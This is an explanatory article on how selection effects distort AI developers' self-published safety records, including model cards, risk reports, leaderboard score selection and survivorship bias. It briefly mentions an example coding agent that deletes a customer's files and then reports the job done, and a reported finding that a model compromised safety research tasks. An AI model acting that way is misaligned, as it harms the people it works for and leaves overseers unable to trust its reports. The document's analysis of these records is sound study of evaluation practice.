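# Selection effects in self-reported AI safety and reliability records

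## How a track record is made and where cases drop out

A track record summarizes how a system or developer performed over a set of past cases. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, a case may be a conversation, a safety test, or one run of an agent (a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself). A selection effect is an error that arises because the recorded cases differ systematically from the cases that occurred. AI companies write many of the public records of their own systems' safety, so they choose which cases to include or leave the selection to circumstance.

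Two further terms come from statistics. The sampling frame is the full list of cases from which those in a record were drawn. The denominator is the number of opportunities for failure. If a company reports ten failures in 1,000 conversations, the denominator is 1,000. The sampling frame could be all customer conversations or only those of staff trying out the product, and the two groups could see very different failure rates.

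### The documents in which developers report on themselves

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the format in 2019. A system card does the same for a whole product, which may combine several models with other software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one with each new release. Developers largely decide how much to include in a card. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, compares several cards. Meta had listed the sources of the training data for its LLaMA model, with percentages, but for LLaMA 2 it disclosed only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". The agency complained that readers have trouble telling whether a developer is obscuring information or doesn't know it.

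Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had safety-specific fields. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance keywords its card contained, but the number differed visibly between developers. Keyword counts are a crude measure of candour, but the pattern fits with each company deciding for itself what to put in its cards.

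A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of the severe risks from its models, often built like a safety case. An early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), judged the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be very low, though not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some that it uses only internally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed these reports as a gain in transparency and noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

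An incident disclosure is a notice to the public or an authority that something went wrong. It describes a single failure, so it usually has no denominator.

### Five steps from event to publication

When a coding agent deletes some of a customer's files and then reports that the job is done, the failure reaches a public record only if someone notices it, its outcome becomes final, someone judges that it counts, and the developer publishes it.

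Many of the cases in safety records come from tests, so a case can go missing at the outset because nobody runs the test that would reveal it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warned that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Weak tests can have a similar effect unintentionally, because a dangerous ability that stays hidden during a test leaves no case to report. In the public history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) recorded that some of its 2024 evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models as a result.

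After a failure occurs, someone has to notice it. Its detection probability is the chance that it comes to light and enters the record. The customer may not open the damaged folder for months, and the agent's message was reassuring. Nobody chose to omit this incident, but its detection probability depends partly on decisions about how much to spend on logs and monitoring.

Settling the outcome of a case also takes time. For example, someone may have to investigate whether the agent or one of the customer's scripts deleted the files. Until the investigation is finished, the case is neither a success nor a failure, and a report due in the meantime may well leave it out. Routine successes need no investigation, so they don't face this delay. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI illustrates how long the process can take. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator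 Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and file a final report within 60 days after that. A company could also deliberately prolong an investigation that might embarrass it, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it was stalling or being thorough.

Next, someone decides which cases count. Anthropic promises in its policy to describe "noteworthy cases" in which its safety practices departed from its previous risk report, and Anthropic itself judges what is noteworthy. A rule written in good faith can also remove cases. If a company counts only failures of the version it released, it leaves out a failure in a version that it retrained a week before launch. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard reporting of AI tests, therefore asks developers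 whether they ran an evaluation on earlier versions and did not report it.

Publication is the last stage at which a case can drop out. A lawyer may advise against including it, or an editor may cut it for length. A developer may also run a test several times and publish only the best score. *Evaluation Cards* uses the old term "file drawer" for the risk from results that stay unpublished.

Kolt and colleagues note that developers may misreport "inadvertently or deliberately", and which is more likely depends on which of the five steps is involved. A company can't deliberately hide a particular failure that nobody noticed. By the time of publication, someone usually knows about the case, so leaving it out is a decision. Many omissions in between fit neither description, such as those that result when a manager sets a low monitoring budget with no particular failure in mind. A missing failure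 changes the reported rate by the same amount whether or not anyone meant to leave it out. Intent still matters for blame and for remedies, since penalties for concealment will not recover failures that the company never saw.

### The reporting-odds formula

Let F be the number of failures that occurred and S the number of successes. Let r_F be the reporting rate for failures, meaning the share of them that survives all five steps, and r_S the same for successes. The published record then contains r_F × F failures and r_S × S successes. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of failure that a reader sees:

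reported odds = (r_F × F) / (r_S × S) = true odds × (r_F / r_S)

If 50 of 1,000 cases are failures, the true failure rate is 5%. But if every success and only one failure in five reaches the record, the reader sees 950 successes and 10 failures, a failure rate of about 1%.

A track record can omit most failures even if no single step is scandalous. Suppose staff notice 80% of the failures that occur, settle 70% of those in time, judge that 60% of the settled cases count, and publish 60% of those that count. The published record would then include about one in five failures.

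Only the ratio of the two reporting rates enters the formula. A developer that published one case in five regardless of outcome would show 10 failures among 200 cases, which is the correct rate. The record in the example contains 96% of all cases but understates the failure rate by a factor of nearly five. Machine learning researchers call selection that depends on the outcome alone "label bias", as in *Correcting Classifiers for Sample Selection Bias in Two-Phase Case-Control Studies*.

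A reader who knew the ratio could correct the error. The table shows which true rates could produce the same reported figure of 10 in 960 if the record includes every success.

| Share of failures reported | True failure rate |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0% |
| One in two | 2.1% |
| One in five | 5.0% |
| One in ten | 9.5% |
| One in twenty | 17.4% |

Comparisons between developers are biased in the same way. If two companies both have a true failure rate of 5%, and one publishes every failure while the other publishes one in five, the more open company appears to have five times the odds of failure. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* describes how epidemiologists correct for this by dividing the observed odds ratio between two groups by the ratio that selection alone would produce. The selection rates are hard to get. That study's data on severe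 COVID-19 did not include patients who never reached a hospital. The researchers had data on deaths outside hospital but had to estimate the rest, and for AI failures there is often no equivalent of a death register.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

If every count in the example were a thousand times larger, the record would show 10,000 failures in 960,000 cases, and the rate would still be about 1%. The estimate would look much more precise, because the usual 95% confidence interval (the range that allows for chance variation) would narrow from about 0.4–1.7% to 1.02–1.06%. But neither interval includes the true rate of 5%.

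The statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave this a general form. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the gap between the average in a record and the average over all cases is always a product of three quantities:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of all cases that the record contains, σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between a case's outcome and its presence in the record. In the example f is 0.96, σ is 0.218 and ρ is −0.89, so the identity gives an error of −0.04, the difference between the recorded rate of 1% and the true rate of 5%. The identity is exact, and its only assumption is that the recorded outcomes are correct. Under random sampling ρ shrinks as the population grows, which is why a small random sample can describe a large country. When people or companies select themselves, nothing forces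 ρ to shrink, and the error disappears only once the record contains every case.

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. Among people reporting a vote for Donald Trump, a ρ of about −0.005 made some 2.3 million survey responses about as informative as 400 from a true random sample. By the same calculation, the 960 published cases in the example and the 960,000 are each about as informative as 30 cases drawn at random. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that, in a 2024 election poll, states with bigger samples had bigger errors in predicting Trump's share.

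The clearest test so far is *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021), which compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official counts. One survey sampled active Facebook users and received about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. Another used a panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post and given tablets if they lacked internet access. It was off by about 4 points, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

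*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to that paper, accepted that size guarantees nothing but objected that ρ also picks up errors other than selection and does not show whether a survey is fit for following trends. A safety record can also be used to follow trends if the ratio r_F / r_S stays constant, because the reported odds then change in proportion to the true odds, even though their level is wrong. But developers keep changing their monitoring, which can change this ratio. If failures in the example fall from 50 to 40 per 1,000 while better monitoring doubles the share reported to two in five, the record will show 16 failures in 976 cases. The reported failure rate will have risen by more than half even though the true rate fell.

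Nothing in the original example is untrue, and checking each of the 960 entries against the company's logs would reveal no mistakes. Readers form a false belief because they assume that the published cases resemble the missing ones. A sampling frame gives some protection. A reader who knew that there had been 1,000 cases would see that 40 were missing, and could work out that the true rate was between 1% and 5%.

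A conclusion can also be correct when the record behind it is incomplete. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and agreed that the model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR's agreement drew on other evidence, including its own tests.

### Reasons to disclose and to withhold

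Kolt and colleagues list three incentives to withhold failures. Reporting one can damage a developer's reputation, expose it to lawsuits, and give useful information to competitors. They also describe a coordination problem, since a company may hesitate to report its failures unless its rivals will too. The comparison of two developers above shows why that hesitation is reasonable.

Even a developer that didn't care about looking good would have reasons to withhold cases. A detailed account of how someone got past a model's safeguards can serve as instructions for doing it again. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on child sexual abuse material, points out that documenting safeguards helps well-meaning users find well-protected models but also helps offenders find vulnerable ones. Case files may also contain customers' private conversations.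 Anthropic's policy lists public safety, privacy, legal obligations and trade secrets among its grounds for redacting a risk report.

These reasons are sound, but they still bias the record because they apply mostly to failures. Publishing a log of a successful attack is dangerous, whereas publishing a log of an ordinary helpful answer usually isn't, so even conscientious redaction lowers r_F without changing r_S. Most of these reasons apply only to the details of a case, so a developer could withhold the details of forty failures and still publish the count. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists, which helps but does not reveal how many cases each one covers.

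On the other hand, Kolt and colleagues argue that shared reports let other developers learn from a failure and let regulators respond to risks they would otherwise miss. Staff can also push their own company to report accurately. Anthropic has committed to showing the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading.

The law is now a further reason that cases drop out of the public record. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it protects whistleblowers (Goodwin, 2025). Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. But these reports go to the state's Office of Emergency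 Services, and the law exempts certain reports from public-records requests (text hosted by Sidley). The public will instead get an annual anonymised summary, which the office must begin issuing by January 1, 2027.

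## Choosing which tests and scores to publish

A developer writing a model card decides which tests to include and, for any test it ran more than once, which score to publish. Either choice can make a model look safer than it is, even if every published figure is accurate. We can use elementary statistics to calculate how much a developer can gain by choosing among scores. The effect of leaving out whole tests is harder to calculate because it depends on results that readers never see.

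### The best of several scores

Any score from a limited number of trials varies by chance. If a developer measures the same model ten times and publishes the best result, the figure will usually flatter the model, because the luckiest measurement wins. Suppose the N measurements are independent and scatter normally around the true score with a standard deviation of σ. Then

expected best score = true score + m(N) × σ

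where m(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one measurement, 0.56 for two and 1.54 for ten. The first nine extra attempts add more than the next ninety, since m(100) is only 2.51.

Many safety tests measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed. Here a low score is good, so the developer would pick the minimum and the error is subtracted. Take a model with a true rate of 10% and a test of 200 attempts. The standard deviation of the measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The lowest of ten measurements is on average 1.54 × 2.1 = 3.3 points too low, so the card would show about 6.7%. (The normal distribution is an approximation here, and the exact binomial figure is 6.9%.)

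| Measurements | m(N) | Lowest rate, 200 attempts each | Lowest rate, 2,000 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.2% | 8.5% |

The error matters more when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose the company has promised to release the model only if its measured rate is below 7%. This model has about a 6% chance of passing a single test and about a 44% chance of passing at least one of ten.

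Larger tests reduce this error because it comes from chance variation in each score, unlike in the earlier example, where the record lacks most of its failures. The error is also smaller if the ten measurements reuse the same 200 prompts, because their chance errors are then correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the lowest measurement is about 7.7% on average.

A team can make this error unintentionally. It might rerun a test after fixing a fault in the grading software, then again with a different system prompt, and stop once the result looks right. If the card stated the number of runs, readers could roughly correct for the error.

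In practice, developers usually compare different versions of a model and, sensibly, release the one that scores best. Because the versions differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of σ_true and the measurements add noise of σ_noise, the winner's measured lead over the average version is m(N) × √(σ_true² + σ_noise²). The real share of that lead is σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ_noise²), and the rest tends to disappear when someone tests the winner again.

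### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented case of developers choosing which scores to publish concerns popularity rather than safety. Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, lets anyone enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators use the votes to score each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests. By 2025, companies and journalists were treating the ranking as a standard measure of progress.

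Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many versions of a model in private and published only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers used a script to collect about 5,800 contests and ask the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 43 when a separate leaderboard for images was included. The attributions are approximate because they rest on the models' own answers, and 14 models remained unidentified.

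People could also easily have mistaken the score of Meta's public entry for that of the version they could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, the operators complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

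Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much private testing could raise a score. They drew the true scores of several versions from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200, kept the highest, and repeated this 100 times for each number of versions. With ten versions, the highest score averaged about 100 points above the mean. This implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. Elsewhere, the revised paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, which implies a standard deviation less than half as large.

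They also ran a live experiment, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model without telling the operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers disclosed that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

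The operators, whose organisation is now called Arena, published a reply. They called the variance in the simulation arbitrary and estimated the gain from selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. They noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. They also denied favouritism, arguing that any developer could test privately and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. They said that helping developers find their best model is part of a good benchmark's purpose.

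Much of this disagreement is about whether to count the whole gain from choosing the best version or only the part due to luck. By the formulas in Singh and colleagues, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 50 identical models would then gain about 14 points from luck alone, which is close to Arena's figure. If the versions really differed, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring of 50 would lead the average version by about 47 points, of which about 43 would be genuine and 4 luck. Arena is therefore right that a large gain mostly reflects versions that voters do prefer, and that new votes remove the false part. It is also right about overlapping intervals, but this does not answer the criticism, because choosing the highest score gains points from differences that are within the margin of error.

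The complaint about fairness also still holds, because a developer with fifty attempts will usually outrank an equally good developer with one. A version that voters prefer may be no better at anything else. Similarly, the version with the lowest attack success rate on one set of prompts may really resist those prompts better but be no safer against others.

Private testing also gave developers more of the users' prompts. When the Cohere team went from testing one version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, training a model mostly on Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live voting. A reader who sees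 only a final score can't separate the effect of training to the test from the effect of selection.

Some of the rules have since changed. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy last updated on April 30, 2026, Arena marks a score as preliminary if it collected the votes before the model's release, and keeps the mark until enough new votes come in. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and logs changes to its methods in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which still had new entries in October 2026. Once a test of a public model begins, the developer cannot stop it or hold back the score.

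Developers may still test several versions of an unreleased model, receive the scores privately and withdraw any version. Singh and colleagues had asked above all that every score be published permanently, and had suggested a cap of about three versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. A score can be based on as few as 1,000 votes, so the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would initially score about 22 points too high. Readers cannot tell from the word "preliminary" whether there were 27 versions or one.

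### Tests missing from the card

To find out which tests a developer left out, someone has to compare its reports with those of other developers and outside testers. *Evaluation Cards* did this for public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It pooled results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, matched different names for the same model or benchmark, and recorded who had reported each score. The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

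Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, so readers had no second report to check the scores against. In 181 groups, several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of these (51.9%) their scores differed by more than 5%. The rate depends heavily on the unit of counting, since only 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporting party showed a gap that large. The 5% threshold also ignores chance variation, and testers often use different settings, so a disagreement alone is not evidence that someone chose a flattering score.

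Developers have the most room to make unnoticed choices in a test's settings, which they rarely disclose. Among 180 pairs with results reported by both the developer and an outside party, the outside reports gave on average 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers' reports gave none.

Results that came only from the developer were rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8%, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. This is reassuring about public safety benchmarks, but system cards also rely on private tests that outsiders can't obtain and so can't repeat. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, for example, included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons.

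Researchers can more easily see what a developer has left unreported when they start from a list of topics instead of a list of benchmarks. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for evaluations of seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on each topic, where 0 meant no evaluation and 3 meant enough detail to understand and interpret the result.

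First-party reports, from the developers themselves, averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Some of this gap probably comes from how the team found its sources. It searched for outside papers topic by topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so it included a paper on bias because the paper evaluated bias. But it included a developer's report because the developer had released a model, and gave the report a zero for every topic it left out. The comparison shows that outsiders cover subjects that developers neglect, but it exaggerates how much more thorough they are.

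The changes over time are more informative because they come from comparing developers' reports with one another. The average mark for environmental costs was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 three years later. Different companies released models in those two quarters, but the researchers also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

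Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, who gave various reasons for not evaluating or reporting some effects. One described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies that feared looking bad "just don't report anything". Others gave more innocent reasons, such as a shortage of staff and the lack of any accepted way to measure some of these effects. Ten interviews are too few to show which reason is most common, but they do show that there is more than one.

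Omitting details of a test can matter as much as omitting the whole test. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared reports on three models from spring 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro) with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. McCaslin and Righetti had helped write the checklist. The three researchers assessed each test in each report and sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

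At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, and none met the other seven. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or a clear statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the reports did together. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least in part, compared with 11 of 20 for o3 and 11 of 23 for Opus 4. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the results provide little evidence about less open companies. The researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over the years.

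Omitting a comparison can change what readers conclude from a score. On tests of dangerous knowledge, where a higher score is worse, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

The other example is a test of practical virology. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's figure was accurate, but the easier format may have hidden a real increase in ability. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI's use of the easier version is not evidence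 that it avoided the harder one.

A developer can also publish an unwelcome result where few readers will give it much weight. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The card included a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula's researchers complained that the card reported these declines with little emphasis, beneath a reassuring headline. They saw a similar pattern in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5. They judged Anthropic more open than its rivals about comparisons with competitors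 and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

This is a milder fault than omission because a careful reader could find the results. Simula's criticism also depended on Anthropic having published them, and a company that omitted such findings would have given its critics less evidence. Simula also found that several of the card's strongest benchmark results depend on internal software or settings that outsiders cannot use.

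Some models are released without a card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one in late March 2025, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported two weeks later in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The company had promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports for major new models. A spokesperson told them that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. OpenAI had published the card for its research agent, Deep Research, weeks after launch. A late card can be complete and honest, but people who adopted the product in the meantime did so without it.

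### How to read a missing result

Economists have an argument that selective publication should not matter much, because readers will treat silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose that developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If no one published, readers would assume that each developer had the average score of 50, so developers above 50 would gain by publishing. Readers would then assume an average of 25 for the rest, so developers between 25 and 50 would publish too. The process continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has no reason to publish.

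On this argument, which economists call unravelling, voluntary disclosure reveals nearly everything, and readers can infer that a missing result is nearly the worst possible. This holds only if readers know that the developer has a result. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that if some firms have no information and cannot prove that they have none, firms with bad news can hide among them.

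Suppose, with the same scores, that three developers in four have run the test and readers cannot tell which. Developers who have run it will publish if their score is higher than the one readers assume for a silent developer. The cutoff settles at 33. A quarter of all developers are then silent because they never ran the test, and their true scores average 50. Another quarter are silent because they scored below 33, and their scores average 17. The average for the whole silent group is 33, which is what readers assume, so no one has a reason to act differently.

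In this example the worst third of tested developers stay hidden, even though readers reason perfectly. More testing reduces the hiding only slowly. If the share of developers who run the test is q, those who have run it stay silent below a score of

cut-off = 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

With q at 99%, the cut-off is still 9, so the worst 9% of tested developers can be mistaken for untested ones. Readers who average the published scores do much worse, because with q at 75% they would see an average of 67 when the true average is 50.

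Dye's version fits model cards better than the original argument does. A developer may leave a biological test out of a card because it never ran the test, because it withheld the result for security reasons, or because the result was alarming. If careful developers often stay silent for good reasons, others can more easily do so for bad ones. Readers can sometimes narrow the possibilities. For example, a company that published detailed bias results for earlier models evidently knows how to run such tests, so its later silence is more suspicious than a newcomer's. Registering tests in advance would show whether a developer had planned one.

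Readers may fail to draw the right conclusion even when there is no such ambiguity. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round one participant, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second participant, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were high. Receivers knew that the sender always had a number, so Dye's explanation for silence did not apply. In theory, senders should have revealed everything except perhaps a 1.

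Instead, senders revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones. When they withheld a number, receivers on average guessed too high, so the senders benefited. Senders predicted those guesses accurately on average, which suggests that they were deliberately exploiting the receivers' credulity. Receivers became more sceptical when they got repeated feedback about the numbers they had been guessing. Regulators and specialist evaluators may start out warier than laboratory participants, but readers of model cards seldom get such feedback, because the results a developer leaves out rarely become public.

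## Models, products and tests that disappear from the record

Results can also go missing because the model, product or test they came from is no longer available. Survivorship bias is the selection effect that arises when failures drop out of a record, leaving only the survivors. Statisticians often explain it with a story about wartime aircraft, and economists have measured it in the records of investment funds.

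### Wald's damaged aircraft

In the popular story, American officers in 1943 saw that returning bombers had most of their bullet holes in the fuselage, and planned to put armour there. The mathematician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit in the engines were not coming back. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman compared the story with the surviving documents and found very little evidence for its best parts. Wald's memoranda are technical and give no advice about armour. Casselman softened this verdict in a postscript after learning of a note by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis. Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald reasoned from the planes that had not returned.

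Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of the wartime memoranda, began with the number of planes that set out. In one hypothetical example, 400 planes leave and 359 return. Of these, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. If enemy fire brought down all 41 missing planes, then 160 planes took at least one hit. Let q be the chance of surviving a hit, and assume it is the same for every hit. Each plane that returned with one hit then stands for 1/q planes that took one, each plane with two hits stands for 1/q² planes, and so on:

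68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is about 0.85, so a hit brings down a plane 15% of the time.

In the example, the engines make up 26.9% of the plane's surface but have only 19.3% of the holes in returning planes (39 holes), while the fuselage makes up 34.6% of the surface and has 38.6% of the holes (78 holes). To estimate the chance that a plane survives a hit to a given part, Wald multiplied q, the overall chance of surviving a hit, by the part's share of the holes divided by its share of the surface. For the engines this gives 0.85 × 19.3 / 26.9 = 0.61, so an engine hit downs the plane 39% of the time. A fuselage hit downs it 5% of the time.

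Wald pointed out that the holes in the returning planes were not enough evidence to settle the matter. If all the holes were in one area, the enemy might never have hit the other area, or every hit there might have been fatal. To tell which happened, an analyst has to know how shots spread over a plane, and Wald suggested firing dummy bullets to find out. According to CNA, the research centre that published the reprint, analysts later used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

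### Mutual funds that closed

Companies tend to close mutual funds that perform badly or merge them into better ones, so a database of funds still in operation leaves out the whole history of the funds that disappeared. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) tracked funds that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later merged, and estimated the bias at about 0.9 percentage points a year. They restated that figure in *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (2001). After adjustment for risk, the surviving funds trailed their benchmark by 0.13% a year and the vanished ones by 2.88%. The average fund trails by about 0.7%, so the bias is large enough to make a group of funds that trails its benchmark appear to beat it.

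Estimates of survivorship bias in mutual fund returns vary with the method and the period. Carhart (1997), in a draft of *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, cited earlier estimates of 0.2% to 1.4% a year. The final version, by Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), covered 2,071 American funds, of which 725 had disappeared by the end of 1995. These had performed about 4% a year worse than the survivors. The bias was 0.07% a year in one-year samples but about 1% in samples longer than 15 years, so a long record is not automatically more trustworthy than a short one. The bias grows because companies usually close funds after several years of poor results, which means each year's return counts in several decisions about whether to keep the fund. If they closed funds after a single bad year, the annual bias would be the same for any length of record.

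*Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) used numerical examples to show that survivorship bias can create an appearance of skill, without measuring the bias itself. Among volatile funds, the losers close and the lucky ones stay, so the survivors that did well in one year also tend to have done well in the next. *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias* (Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1997) repeated the simulation with 600 equally skilled funds and removed the worst tenth each year. After four years 393 remained, and past winners appeared to keep winning. When the researchers sorted the simulated funds into eight groups instead of two, the worst past performers did better afterwards than the groups just above them. Real funds did not show this sign of survivorship bias, which suggests that their persistence was at least partly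 genuine.

A database that lists closed funds can still be biased if their results are missing. The one that Elton and colleagues examined in 2001 had "Survivor Bias Free" in its title and listed closed funds. But it had no monthly returns for 51 of 154 small funds, and 50 of those 51 had merged, closed or disappeared. The researchers estimated that the missing returns inflated average performance by about 0.36 percentage points a year, an effect about 40% as large as the ordinary survivorship bias.

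### A hundred versions of a model

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model. Fifty fail on average once in 1,000 uses, and the other fifty once in 100. The developer tests each version 100 times, withdraws any that fails even once, and reports only on the rest.

A good version gets through the trial with a probability of 0.999^100, or 90%, and a bad one with a probability of 0.99^100, or 37%. On average 45.2 good versions and 18.3 bad ones remain, about 64 in all. Their record shows some 6,400 uses without a failure, but their true failure rate is

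(45.2 × 0.1% + 18.3 × 1%) / 63.5 = 0.36%

Part of the improvement is real, since the developer has cut the average failure rate by about a third, from 0.55% across all 100 versions to 0.36% among the survivors. The remaining drop, from 0.36% to zero, exists only in the record, because under this rule every surviving version has no recorded failures, however bad it is. A reader who treated the 6,400 uses as an ordinary sample would be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.05%, about an eighth of the true rate. If the developer tried the same 64 versions another 100 times each, it should expect about 23 failures.

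| Trial uses per version | Versions left | Recorded failure rate | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 0% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 64 | 0% | 0.36% |
| 300 | 39 | 0% | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | 18 | 0% | 0.10% |

Longer trials make the versions on offer safer, but they also lead the developer to withdraw more of its good versions. When each version is tried 1,000 times, the developer withdraws about 32 of the fifty.

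The number of withdrawals is useful even without further details. A reader who knew that 64 of 100 versions had survived 100 uses could follow Wald and assume that every version had the same failure rate per use, p. Then (1 − p)^100 = 0.64, so p is about 0.45%. If the versions differ, this estimate is conservative because it overstates the survivors' failure rate.

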